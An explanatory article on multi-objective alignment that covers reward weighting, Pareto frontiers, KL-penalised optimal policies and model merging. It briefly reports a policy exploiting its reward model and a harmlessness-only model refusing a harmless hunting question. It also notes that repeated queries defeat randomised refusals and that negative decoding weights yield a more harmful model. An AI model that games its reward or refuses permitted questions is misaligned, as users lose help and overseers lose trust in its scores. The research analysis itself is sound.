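# Weights, Pareto frontiers and regret bounds in multi-objective AI alignment

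## What does it mean to trade off several reward objectives?

Multi-objective alignment is the study of how to train an AI model toward several goals at once. For a chat assistant, the two standard goals are helpfulness, meaning that a reply does what the user asked, and harmlessness, meaning that it does not cause or assist harm. Developers usually give each reply a separate numerical reward for each goal, then combine the rewards using weights. The tools for reasoning about such combinations, and most of the terms below, come from multi-objective optimisation, a field much older than language models.

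In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) give a small example of a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a language model that takes the desired weights in its prompt, and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and several others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and told the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. The refusal prevents very little harm and leaves the user without an answer, but a score for harmlessness alone does not include that loss to the user.

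*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a higher-stakes case in which a user asks for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The user could be a fireworks technician or someone building a bomb. OpenAI's model o3 answered a neutrally worded version in full but refused outright when a more suspicious wording asked for the same information. GPT-5, whose safety training was different, withheld the figures but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer. The possible replies therefore include a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal, and which is best depends on how much each goal counts.

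### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Models acquire such behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This training changes the model's policy, written π, which is its rule for choosing a reply. A language model's policy is a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then ask people to pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores any reply. Finally, the policy generates replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. RLHF is now only one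 stage of a longer process, which also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects the comparisons to the scores. If two replies y and y′ have scores r(y) and r(y′), the predicted probability that a person prefers y is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

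The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, and a policy that maximises its score alone may end up exploiting its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The standard remedy is a KL penalty. Developers keep a reference policy π_ref, often the model as it stood before this stage, and maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the replies the trained policy produces. If the reference policy gives a reply a probability of 0.1 and the trained policy gives it 0.4, the logarithm is about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that reply is about 0.14. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy.

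In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested how soon a policy begins to exploit its reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first and scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model rated the policy more highly than the second did. Bai and colleagues point out that the two models may share some errors, so the test could well understate the problem. Their KL penalty was nevertheless so small (0.001) that they suspected it was unnecessary.

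### Why developers keep separate rewards

Annotators can compare replies on each objective separately, or they can pick the better reply overall and let one reward model cover helpfulness, harmlessness and everything else. Separate comparisons can be easier to make. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, observe that people find it easier to compare two essays on novelty or on clarity than to compare them overall. Separate comparisons also record how the replies differ on each objective. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where the reply that complies is more helpful and the reply that refuses is safer. An annotator who has to name a single winner must weigh helpfulness against safety, and nobody can recover from the data how they did it. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators rank the two qualities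 independently, and trained one model on each ranking.

A single reward model can learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the two kinds of training data may interfere with each other. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if refusals tend to win harmlessness comparisons and lose helpfulness ones. Models trained on a mixture learned to judge both. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, and got less encouraging results when they tested them on pairs of replies with a known right choice. On dangerous requests that call for a refusal, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 96% of the time and the mixed models 42%. On innocent requests that merely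 look dangerous, the helpfulness-only models scored 91% and the mixed models 64%. But these were small networks, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models improve on both qualities together and depend less on the mix of data, so the interference may be much weaker in the reward models that leading developers use.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes a more general case for keeping rewards separate. An engineer who combines the objectives into one number in advance has to guess how that number will affect behaviour, and makes a decision that should belong to someone else, such as a government that manages a reservoir. Some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum, and people change their minds, which forces retraining. A single number also explains very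 little. If a robot breaks a vase, we learn little from hearing that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451, whereas separate rewards can show us that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point.

Developers combine rewards in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then adds a third reward, the predicted chance that a user will react to the reply with a heart emoji, at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the highest setting raised heart reactions by 28% but lowered the helpfulness score more than the middle setting did. Han and colleagues warn that pushing this reward too far produces repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes separate reward models for helpfulness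 and safety, but each general query comes from one of two datasets and receives only the matching reward, so the balance presumably depends on the mix of queries. Yuan and colleagues multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so that a clearly unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is.

### Value vectors, dominance and the frontier

The objective value J_i(π) is the average reward that policy π earns on objective i, over prompts and replies. The value vector J(π) lists these averages for all objectives. With two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, J(π) is a point in the plane, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis.

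A scalarization is any rule that turns the value vector into one number to optimise. The most common is linear scalarization, the weighted sum

w_1 J_1(π) + w_2 J_2(π) + …,

where the weight vector w consists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, adopt this convention partly because it lets one read the weights as percentages. The reading is only as good as the scales behind it. If someone doubles every helpfulness score, equal weights begin to act like weights of two thirds and one third, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

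Dominance avoids this difficulty because it compares policies one objective at a time. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto frontier is the set of value vectors of all such policies. A policy is weakly Pareto optimal, which is a weaker condition, if no other policy is strictly better on every objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with five possible actions. Two score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7), and the other three are worse than (0.8, 0.7) on both objectives. Only the action scoring (0.8, 0.7) is Pareto optimal, but the one scoring (0.8, 0.2) is weakly Pareto optimal because no action beats it on the first objective.

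The same pair of actions shows what can go wrong with a weight of zero. If all the weight is on the first objective, the two actions tie, and a learner may well settle on the worse one. This cannot happen if every weight is positive, because a policy that dominates another then has a larger weighted sum. Lee and colleagues state the general rule that maximising a weighted sum gives a Pareto optimal policy when all weights are positive, but guarantees only a weakly Pareto optimal one when some weight is zero.

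A policy has to give up some of one reward to gain more of another only once it is on the frontier. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that several rewards can rise together while a policy is still poor, and that the conflict becomes unavoidable near the frontier. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that earlier methods only move along a fixed frontier. It proposes rewriting training prompts so that each one engages several objectives, and reports an average gain of 4.6% in overall reward. But the frontier is by definition the best that the available policies can do, so if the rewards, the test prompts and the set of available policies stay the same, the frontier has not moved, and a gain on every objective shows that the earlier policy was below it.

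### Three replies on a sheet of graph paper

An invented example, simple enough to check by hand, will serve for most of what follows. One prompt has three possible replies, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness in that order:

- A, the full answer: (1, 0)
- B, the refusal: (0, 1)
- C, the partial answer: (0.45, 0.45)

On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, A is at (1, 0), B is at (0, 1) and C is at (0.45, 0.45), slightly below and to the left of the straight line from A to B. A is the most helpful, followed by C and then B, and the order is reversed for harmlessness. No single reply therefore dominates another.

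The line from A to B matters because of convexity. A set of points is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A filled disc is convex, but a crescent moon is not, since a line from one tip to the other crosses empty space. The three dots on their own are not convex either, because the point halfway between A and B, (0.5, 0.5), is not one of them. But if a policy can choose its replies at random, the set of value vectors it can achieve becomes convex, which affects C.

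### Regret

A learner still has to find one of these policies, usually by trial and error. The standard measure of how well it does so is regret, the total reward lost over time compared with a stated benchmark. With a single objective, the usual benchmark is the best fixed choice.

Suppose a model can answer in one of two styles, which earn an average reward of 0.8 and 0.5 per round, and the learner does not know which style earns more. Over 100 rounds, the better style would earn 80. A learner that spends 10 rounds on the worse style and 90 on the better one earns 5 + 72 = 77. Its regret is the difference, 3, or 0.03 per round.

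Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. A learner that chooses the worse style in every tenth round does not have sublinear regret, because its average loss stays at 0.03 per round. If the number of bad choices instead grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the regret is 3 after 100 rounds, 30 after 10,000 and 300 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.03 to 0.003 to 0.0003. The total regret still grows without limit in this case, so a learner with sublinear regret may never stop making mistakes.

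Low regret does not mean that the result is good. If both styles are poor, a learner with tiny regret is poor as well. Regret is also measured with the reward function, so if the reward model is faulty, a policy can do almost as well as the benchmark while people like its replies less and less. With several objectives, the loss is a vector, so we must define what counts as a small loss before proving anything about it. Pareto regret is one such definition.

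### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Papers in this field often move quickly between three claims, none of which implies the others: that a policy is on the frontier, that it is the compromise someone wanted, and that a learning method will find it.

A policy that always gives reply B refuses everything, yet it is on the frontier because no other reply reaches a harmlessness of 1. Qiu and colleagues raise the same problem for learning algorithms that aim only to get close to the frontier. Such an algorithm may end at any point on it, and the user can't control which. Conversely, a developer might want reply C, but it remains to be seen whether C is on the frontier once policies can randomise.

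In theory, maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always yields a Pareto optimal policy, but training may not reach the maximum. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts under a range of weights, many of the resulting points were worse than others on both objectives. They attribute this to the two rewards hardly conflicting, which leaves little trade-off to trace. But exact maximisation would not have produced such points at positive weights, so the training must have fallen somewhat short of it. The next sections test each of the three claims, beginning with the frontier and which points on it weights can reach.

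## Can weights reach every point on the frontier?

Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto optimal policy. The converse, that every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, holds only for some sets of policies. Papers on language models often assume that it fails for the sets they study.

The first claim has a short proof. If π′ dominates π, each difference J_i(π′) − J_i(π) is zero or more, and at least one is positive. Multiplying the differences by positive weights and adding them gives a positive number, so π does not have the largest weighted sum.

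This argument applies to any policy, whether it is a lookup table or a large neural network, randomised or deterministic, as long as training finds the maximum. If any weight is zero, the argument guarantees only weak Pareto optimality.

### A reply that no weights select

For the converse, take the three-reply example, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.45, 0.45), and suppose that the policy must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, the weighted sums are:

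- A: w
- B: 1 − w
- C: 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so A or B beats C at every weight. But neither A nor B dominates C, so C is on the frontier of the deterministic policies. C is called an unsupported point because it is on the frontier but maximises no weighted sum.

Whether C can win depends on which side of the straight line from A to B it lies on. If C scored (0.55, 0.55), just above the line, it would win at every w between 0.45 and 0.55.

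Someone may have a good reason to want an unsupported point. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a hypothetical mining company with three possible sites. Two sites hold one mineral each, and the third holds smaller amounts of both. An owner with clients for both minerals may well prefer the third site even if no weights select it, and the survey concludes that this owner's preferences are not linear.

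### What randomising adds

If the policy can choose its reply at random, with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, its average helpfulness is p_A + 0.45p_C and its average harmlessness is p_B + 0.45p_C. These add up to 1 − 0.1p_C, so any probability given to C lowers the total, and the frontier consists of exactly the mixes of A and B. Always giving the partial answer, C, is no longer Pareto optimal, because every mix of A and B that gives A between 45% and 55% of the time dominates it. An even mix, for example, scores (0.5, 0.5).

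With a single objective, randomising cannot raise the best achievable average, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) points out that randomising over several objectives can produce value vectors that no deterministic policy attains. In the example, randomising turns the three dots into a filled triangle with corners A, B and C. A triangle is a simple convex polytope, a convex shape with flat sides and finitely many corners.

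The same holds for tasks with several steps, though the reason is less obvious. Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and influences which state, or situation, comes next. If we average the action probabilities of two policies state by state, the resulting policy may visit the states in different proportions from either of them, and its value vector need not lie halfway between theirs. We can instead describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, usually with later steps counting for less. These shares must be non-negative and satisfy one linear balance equation per state, which matches the flow into the state with the flow out of it. Because there are finitely many of these linear conditions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. We can turn any of them back into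 a policy by dividing each action's share by the total share of its state. The average reward on each objective is a weighted sum of the shares, so the achievable value vectors also form a polytope.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable value vectors form a convex set. They say this contradicts a belief, held for more than a decade, that the set has an irregular shape, and they note that the result also follows from much older work on constrained decision processes. Qiu and colleagues credit them with the convexity result and add that the set is a polytope. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give a proof in a few lines, which shows that the corners all come from deterministic policies.

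A policy does not need to randomise if it can change its behaviour over time. The 2014 survey gives an example with one state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two actions earns about (1.5, 1.5) per step in the long run. If each step counts γ times as much as the step before, alternating dominates always choosing the third action whenever γ is above 0.5.

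The polytope result assumes that the world responds to actions in the same way under every objective, so that only the rewards differ. A developer might break this assumption by scoring helpfulness in conversations with ordinary users and harmlessness in conversations with attackers, who reply differently. Grand-Clément shows that the achievable set is still convex if the policy can use the whole history, as a language model does when it reads the conversation so far. But finding the best policy for a given set of weights becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in general.

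### From a frontier point back to its weights

The converse holds because the achievable set is convex. If a value vector v is on the frontier, no policy achieves a point that is better than v on every objective. With two objectives, these better points form the quadrant above and to the right of v. The quadrant and the achievable set are both convex and do not overlap, so by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a straight line between them, or a hyperplane if there are more than two objectives. The line passes through v because v belongs to the achievable set and lies on the boundary of the quadrant. The whole achievable set is on one side of the line, which means that the line supports the set at v.

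The direction perpendicular to the line gives the weights. Every achievable point has a weighted sum no larger than that of v, and every point in the quadrant has one at least as large. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, we could stay in the quadrant while increasing that objective far enough to push the weighted sum below that of v. Dividing the weights by their total makes them sum to one.

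The argument does not exclude weights of zero. If the achievable set were a quarter of a disc, with its curved edge running from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the point (1, 0) would be Pareto optimal, but it would maximise the weighted sum only when all the weight is on the first objective. This cannot happen when the achievable set has flat sides. To show this, Grand-Clément maximises the plain sum of the objectives among policies at least as good as v on each. Since nothing dominates v, the solution is v. Linear programming then lets us replace each "at least as good" condition with a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, so v also maximises the sum in which each objective i has the positive weight 1 + λ_i.

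Qiu and colleagues combine the two directions. If policies may randomise, the Pareto optimal policies are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum for some set of positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, every maximiser is still Pareto optimal, but some Pareto optimal policies, like reply C, may not maximise any such sum.

### Coverage without control

Suppose a developer wants the full answer (A) 70% of the time and the refusal (B) 30% of the time, a policy that scores (0.7, 0.3). This policy is optimal only when both weights are 0.5, but then every mix of A and B has the same weighted sum, 0.5. A training method that maximises this sum may return any of the mixes, including always A or always B. If the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5, the best policy is always A, and if it is below 0.5, the best policy is always B. No choice of weights therefore reliably produces a mix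 of the two.

Qiu and colleagues raise this objection to weighted sums and recommend Tchebycheff scalarization instead, partly because it can distinguish points on a flat face. Lu, Herman and Yu make the same observation about multi-step tasks, where almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the polytope. The exceptional weights that support a flat face are useless in practice because the slightest numerical error turns them into weights for a corner.

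How much this matters depends on how long the flat faces are. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) work out the structure of these faces for tasks scored by long-run averages. The deterministic policies at the two ends of an edge differ in exactly one state, and a policy on the edge needs to randomise only in that state. With K objectives, a face of the frontier has at most K − 1 dimensions, so any point on it is a mix of at most K deterministic policies, or at most two when the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness.

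We can apply this to a chat model by treating each prompt as a state. We then add to the example a second, equally common but more innocent prompt, for which the full answer scores (1, 0.6) and the refusal scores (0, 1). The best policy answers this prompt in full once w exceeds about 0.29, but still refuses the first until w reaches 0.5. Averaged over both prompts, it scores (0, 1) at weights below 0.29, where it refuses both. Between 0.29 and 0.5 it answers only the more innocent prompt and scores (0.5, 0.8). Above 0.5 it answers both and scores (1, 0.3). A wide range of weights now selects a compromise without any randomness.

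With thousands of prompts that differ in how much harm a helpful answer risks, the prompts would switch between a helpful answer and a refusal one after another as the weights change, and most of the jumps would be small. The abrupt change in the three-reply example is largely a result of having a single prompt. But reply C still never appears, because the weights only determine which prompts get a refusal and never produce a partial answer on a prompt like the first.

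Developers can also bend the flat faces into curves. Lu, Herman and Yu add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward, so that each set of weights has one best policy. A KL penalty has a similar effect. Equal steps in the weights may still produce very unequal steps along the frontier. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality, one for factual accuracy and a fixed KL penalty. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring points was about 5.9 times the smallest. Their method, which measures the gaps and adjusts the weights to even them out, reduced the ratio to about 2.9, though this ratio varied widely between runs.

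### Why papers on language models say the opposite

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture the non-convex parts of a frontier, citing the 2014 survey and the guide by Hayes and colleagues. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) and *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) make the same claim, the latter citing Lu, Wang and colleagues. But the survey states that the supported policies suffice once randomising is allowed, and the guide says the full Pareto set is needed when preferences are non-linear and only deterministic policies are allowed.

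Experiments with deterministic policies show that weights can miss parts of the frontier. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and then takes the best one. With eleven sets of weights, Q-learning missed solutions in the non-convex parts of the frontier, while a version that tracks sets of value vectors found most of them. A language model normally draws its replies at random, so these results become relevant to it only if a developer runs it so that it always picks the most probable next word.

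Lu, Wang and colleagues' second argument is that the map from a network's parameters to its objective values is highly non-convex. This is true, but it doesn't by itself put any point out of reach of the weights. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ gives reply A with probability sin²θ and reply B otherwise. Its value vector (sin²θ, cos²θ) oscillates as θ grows, but the vectors it can reach form exactly the line segment between the value vectors of A and B. Whether weights can select a point depends on the set of achievable vectors, not on how the parameters map to that set. A non-convex map may well prevent training from finding the maximum, but that is a different problem.

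They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and report that adjusting the weights during training gave policies that dominate those from fixed weights. But the fixed-weight runs must then have stopped short of the maximum for their own weights, as Lee and colleagues' summarisation runs did. The experiment is therefore evidence that changing the weights can help training, but not that the frontier curves inward.

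A real dent appears when the model cannot represent the necessary mixtures, even if it does randomise. Suppose a model decides separately whether to write each half of an answer, with the same probability t both times. Writing both halves produces A, writing neither produces B, and writing just one produces C. The value vector works out as

(0.9t + 0.1t², 0.9(1 − t) + 0.1(1 − t)²).

At t = 0.5 this is (0.475, 0.475), below the line from A to B. Raising t always increases helpfulness and lowers harmlessness, so every value of t is Pareto optimal within this family. But any weighted sum is a convex function of t, so maximizing it yields only t = 0 or t = 1. To do better, the model would need to coordinate its two decisions, which a language model can do because the second half of its reply can depend on the first.

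Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that dents in the frontier are common for very small linear networks in which several prediction tasks share one layer. If the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can fit every task as well as possible, so there is no trade-off. If it is narrower, fitting one task better can mean fitting another worse. With a width of one and k tasks, the achievable results form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, and a balanced Pareto optimal point may lie in the valley where surfaces meet, where no weights can reach it. Weights can reach the whole frontier only if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two tasks negatively correlated, which is very unlikely when there are many unrelated tasks. Hu and colleagues also tried 100,000 random sets of weights on three tasks from a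 robotics dataset. The solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well and left much of the balanced middle of the frontier empty.

These results are compatible with *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), which found that adding up the losses matches or beats more elaborate training methods on popular benchmarks. A network may do well on a benchmark even if nobody has checked which compromises the loss weights can reach. Hu and colleagues' networks are only loosely comparable to language models. In their setting the conflict comes from a lack of capacity, whereas A and B conflict because of how the rewards score them, so a larger model would still have to choose. A larger model can, however, represent more mixtures, which should make dents smaller.

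Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, prove that weighted sums recover the whole frontier for a language model if training reaches the maximum for every set of weights and the model can represent every probability distribution over replies. They call both assumptions easy to satisfy. The second is plausible for a single prompt but much less certain for all prompts at once, because one set of parameters has to serve them all and their method trains only a small add-on to a frozen network. They also report that their measured frontiers are convex, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence where they traced the frontier with weighted sums, because exact maximisers of weighted sums form a convex-looking frontier even if the true frontier has dents between them.

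A developer who suspects a dent in the frontier can fill it without retraining by sending each request to one of two trained networks at random. Hu and colleagues point out that the average results then lie on the straight line between those of the two networks. The weights therefore only need to find the corners of the frontier.

### Is a coin flip an acceptable substitute?

An even mix of A and B dominates C on average, but few people would run a chat assistant that way. On the pyrotechnics question, the mix would give half of the users the full details and refuse the other half, regardless of who they are. Someone who intends harm can also ask again. Repeating the question to a model that always gives the partial answer gets no further detail, but if each attempt with the mix is an independent coin flip, five attempts produce at least one full answer 97% of the time, although the average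 harmlessness per reply is still 0.5.

Researchers in other fields have the same reservations. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* warns that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate or even unethical. Hayes and colleagues would exclude a random policy for managing a reservoir if it might open the gates and drain all the water onto a nearby town, however good its other outcomes are. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), choosing between two very different policies with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 gives better averages on both objectives than a moderate deterministic policy, but the paper says the steadier deterministic policy may be preferable for many problems. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a mixture achieves its expected averages only over a large number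 of runs. A company with millions of users has enough runs, but a user who asks one question gets the result of a single run.

The case for randomising is strongest when people care about the averages. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that mixing deterministic policies can balance objectives more fairly than any one of those policies. If we measure fairness by the lower of the two averages, the coin flip scores 0.5 and C scores 0.45. But if we take the lower score of each reply, every reply from the coin flip gets 0, and C still gets 0.45.

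Preferring C to the coin flip may also be a reason to doubt the scores. Suppose the full answer should score −1 on harmlessness instead of 0. The midpoint between A and B then falls to (0.5, 0), C becomes a corner of the achievable set, and any weight on helpfulness between 0.55 and 0.725 selects it. So whether weights can produce the partial answer depends on how far apart the scores are, and in RLHF those distances come from how consistently annotators prefer one reply to another. Nobody asks the annotators whether they prefer the partial answer to a coin flip between the other two, so the fitted scores may well put C on the wrong side of the line between A and B.

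## What policy does a given set of weights produce under a KL penalty?

Without a penalty, the optimum for most weights is a corner of the achievable set, but for the exceptional weights that support a flat face, every point on that face is optimal. Adding a KL penalty makes exactly one policy optimal for any weights, any β above zero and any reference policy, and a short formula gives that policy.

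### The closed form

Take a single prompt and let R(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y) + … be the weighted reward of reply y. The goal is to maximise the average of R(y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The optimal policy is

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log(π_w(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the goal, the reference policy cancels and what remains is

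β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_w).

Only the second term depends on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π_w and positive otherwise, so π_w is the unique optimal policy. The argument applies to each prompt separately, provided the model can represent any distribution over replies.

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e for every β points of weighted reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the policy, because dividing by Z cancels it. A reply with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

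In the three-reply example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and β = 0.5. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. Dividing by β gives 1, 1 and 0.9, and the exponentials are 2.72, 2.72 and 2.46. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, so the value vector is (0.48, 0.48). With weights (0.8, 0.2), the probabilities are 0.56, 0.17 and 0.28, and the value vector is (0.68, 0.29).

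Both points lie inside the unpenalised frontier, where the two values add up to 1 instead of 0.97. The penalty also narrows the range of compromises, since putting all the weight on helpfulness now gives (0.78, 0.19) instead of (1, 0). These policies are still optimal in a narrower sense, because no policy that stays as close to the reference earns a larger weighted reward. With the penalty, a small change in the weights produces a small change in the policy, and the tie at equal weights disappears. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy at equal weights approaches an even mix of A and B, because the reference policy gives them equal probability.

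Under this formula, a developer can also get reply C, the partial answer, through the reference policy, even though no weights would select it on their own. With a uniform reference policy, C is never the most probable reply, because A or B always has a higher weighted reward. But suppose the reference model has learned from cautious human answers, and gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. With equal weights and β = 0.5, the resulting policy still gives C 78% of the time.

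### Changing the weights without retraining

If we train a policy π_i on reward r_i alone, with the same reference and the same β, the formula makes it proportional to π_ref · exp(r_i / β). Now raise each such policy to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The powers of π_ref add up to one, the exponents add up to R/β, and so

π_w(y) ∝ π_1(y)^w_1 · π_2(y)^w_2 · …

In the example, the helpfulness-only policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.09 and 0.23, and the harmlessness-only policy swaps the first two. At equal weights, the square root of the product of the two policies' probabilities is 0.25 for A and for B and 0.23 for C. Scaled to add up to one, these become 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, as before. An ordinary average of the two policies would give 0.39, 0.39 and 0.23. It earns slightly more reward but is further from the reference policy, so its reward minus the KL penalty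 is lower.

The product rule requires the rewards to be combined as a weighted sum. Xiong and Singh point out that it fails for non-linear combinations, where the exponent no longer splits into one term per objective.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the rule into a method called multi-objective decoding. The method uses one model trained for each objective and runs them all side by side. At each step, it raises each model's probability for a possible next token (a word or part of a word) to that model's weight, multiplies the results, and chooses the token with the highest product. A user only has to change the weights to change the compromise between objectives.

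Combining models token by token only approximates the exact product over whole replies, because it rescales the probabilities at every step instead of once per reply. Suppose two models both begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", with probability 0.5 each. After "Sure", both have the same single continuation. After "Sorry", there are two continuations, to which one model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. At equal weights, the exact product begins with "Sure" 62.5% of the time, because it favours replies that are likely under both models. Sampling token by token begins with "Sure" only half the time, because the probabilities at the first step don't reflect the models' later differences.

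Shi and colleagues also bound the loss when the single-objective policies are themselves imperfect. The bound grows with the largest error in the log-probability of any whole reply. That error could be large for a language model, because small errors add up over the hundreds of tokens in a long reply.

In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, multi-objective decoding generally matched or beat retraining on Reddit summaries, but did worse when balancing harmlessness against humour. These experiments compared rewards, but two policies can earn the same reward and behave differently. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) therefore compared the product with the policy that reinforcement learning produces on the combined reward, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the policy was trained on reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the product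 recovered 78% to 108% of the reward gain. In all 11 combinations, it was also closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. The match was worse with DPO, which in this setup learned from a fixed set of ranked replies. The product could be made to earn similar rewards, but it was closer to the trained policy than the reference model was in only 13 of 32 cases. The formula is therefore a fairly good guide to what training does with fresh samples, at least for small models.

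The weights need only add up to one, so some can be negative. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a harmlessness model a weight of −4. The average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 for the helpfulness model alone to −14.9 for the combination, while helpfulness hardly changed. Anyone who can read the probabilities of both models can therefore build one that is more harmful than either, even though neither was trained to be harmful.

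### Averaging parameters instead of probabilities

Running several models at once takes a lot of compute. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Rewarded soups* by averaging the models' parameters. If θ_1 and θ_2 are the parameters of the two single-objective networks, the soup for weights (0.8, 0.2) is one network with parameters 0.8θ_1 + 0.2θ_2.

No formula like the one above guarantees that this network is optimal, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses: that a soup's reward on every objective is at least the weighted average of its ingredients' rewards, and that the soups together cover the frontier. They prove that both hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and curve along the same axes. These conditions are plausible only while the networks' parameters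 stay close together, so the networks must all start from the same pretrained model.

A small counterexample in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that averaging the parameters of two trained networks can fail to produce the optimal policy. Each network scores three possible replies by multiplying two layers of parameters. One network adds 1 to the score of the first reply, and the other adds 1 to the score of the second. With equal weights and a uniform reference, the optimal policy adds ½ to both scores. Averaging the parameters halves each layer, so their product adds only ¼. The merged network therefore changes the scores half as much as it should, as if β had been doubled.

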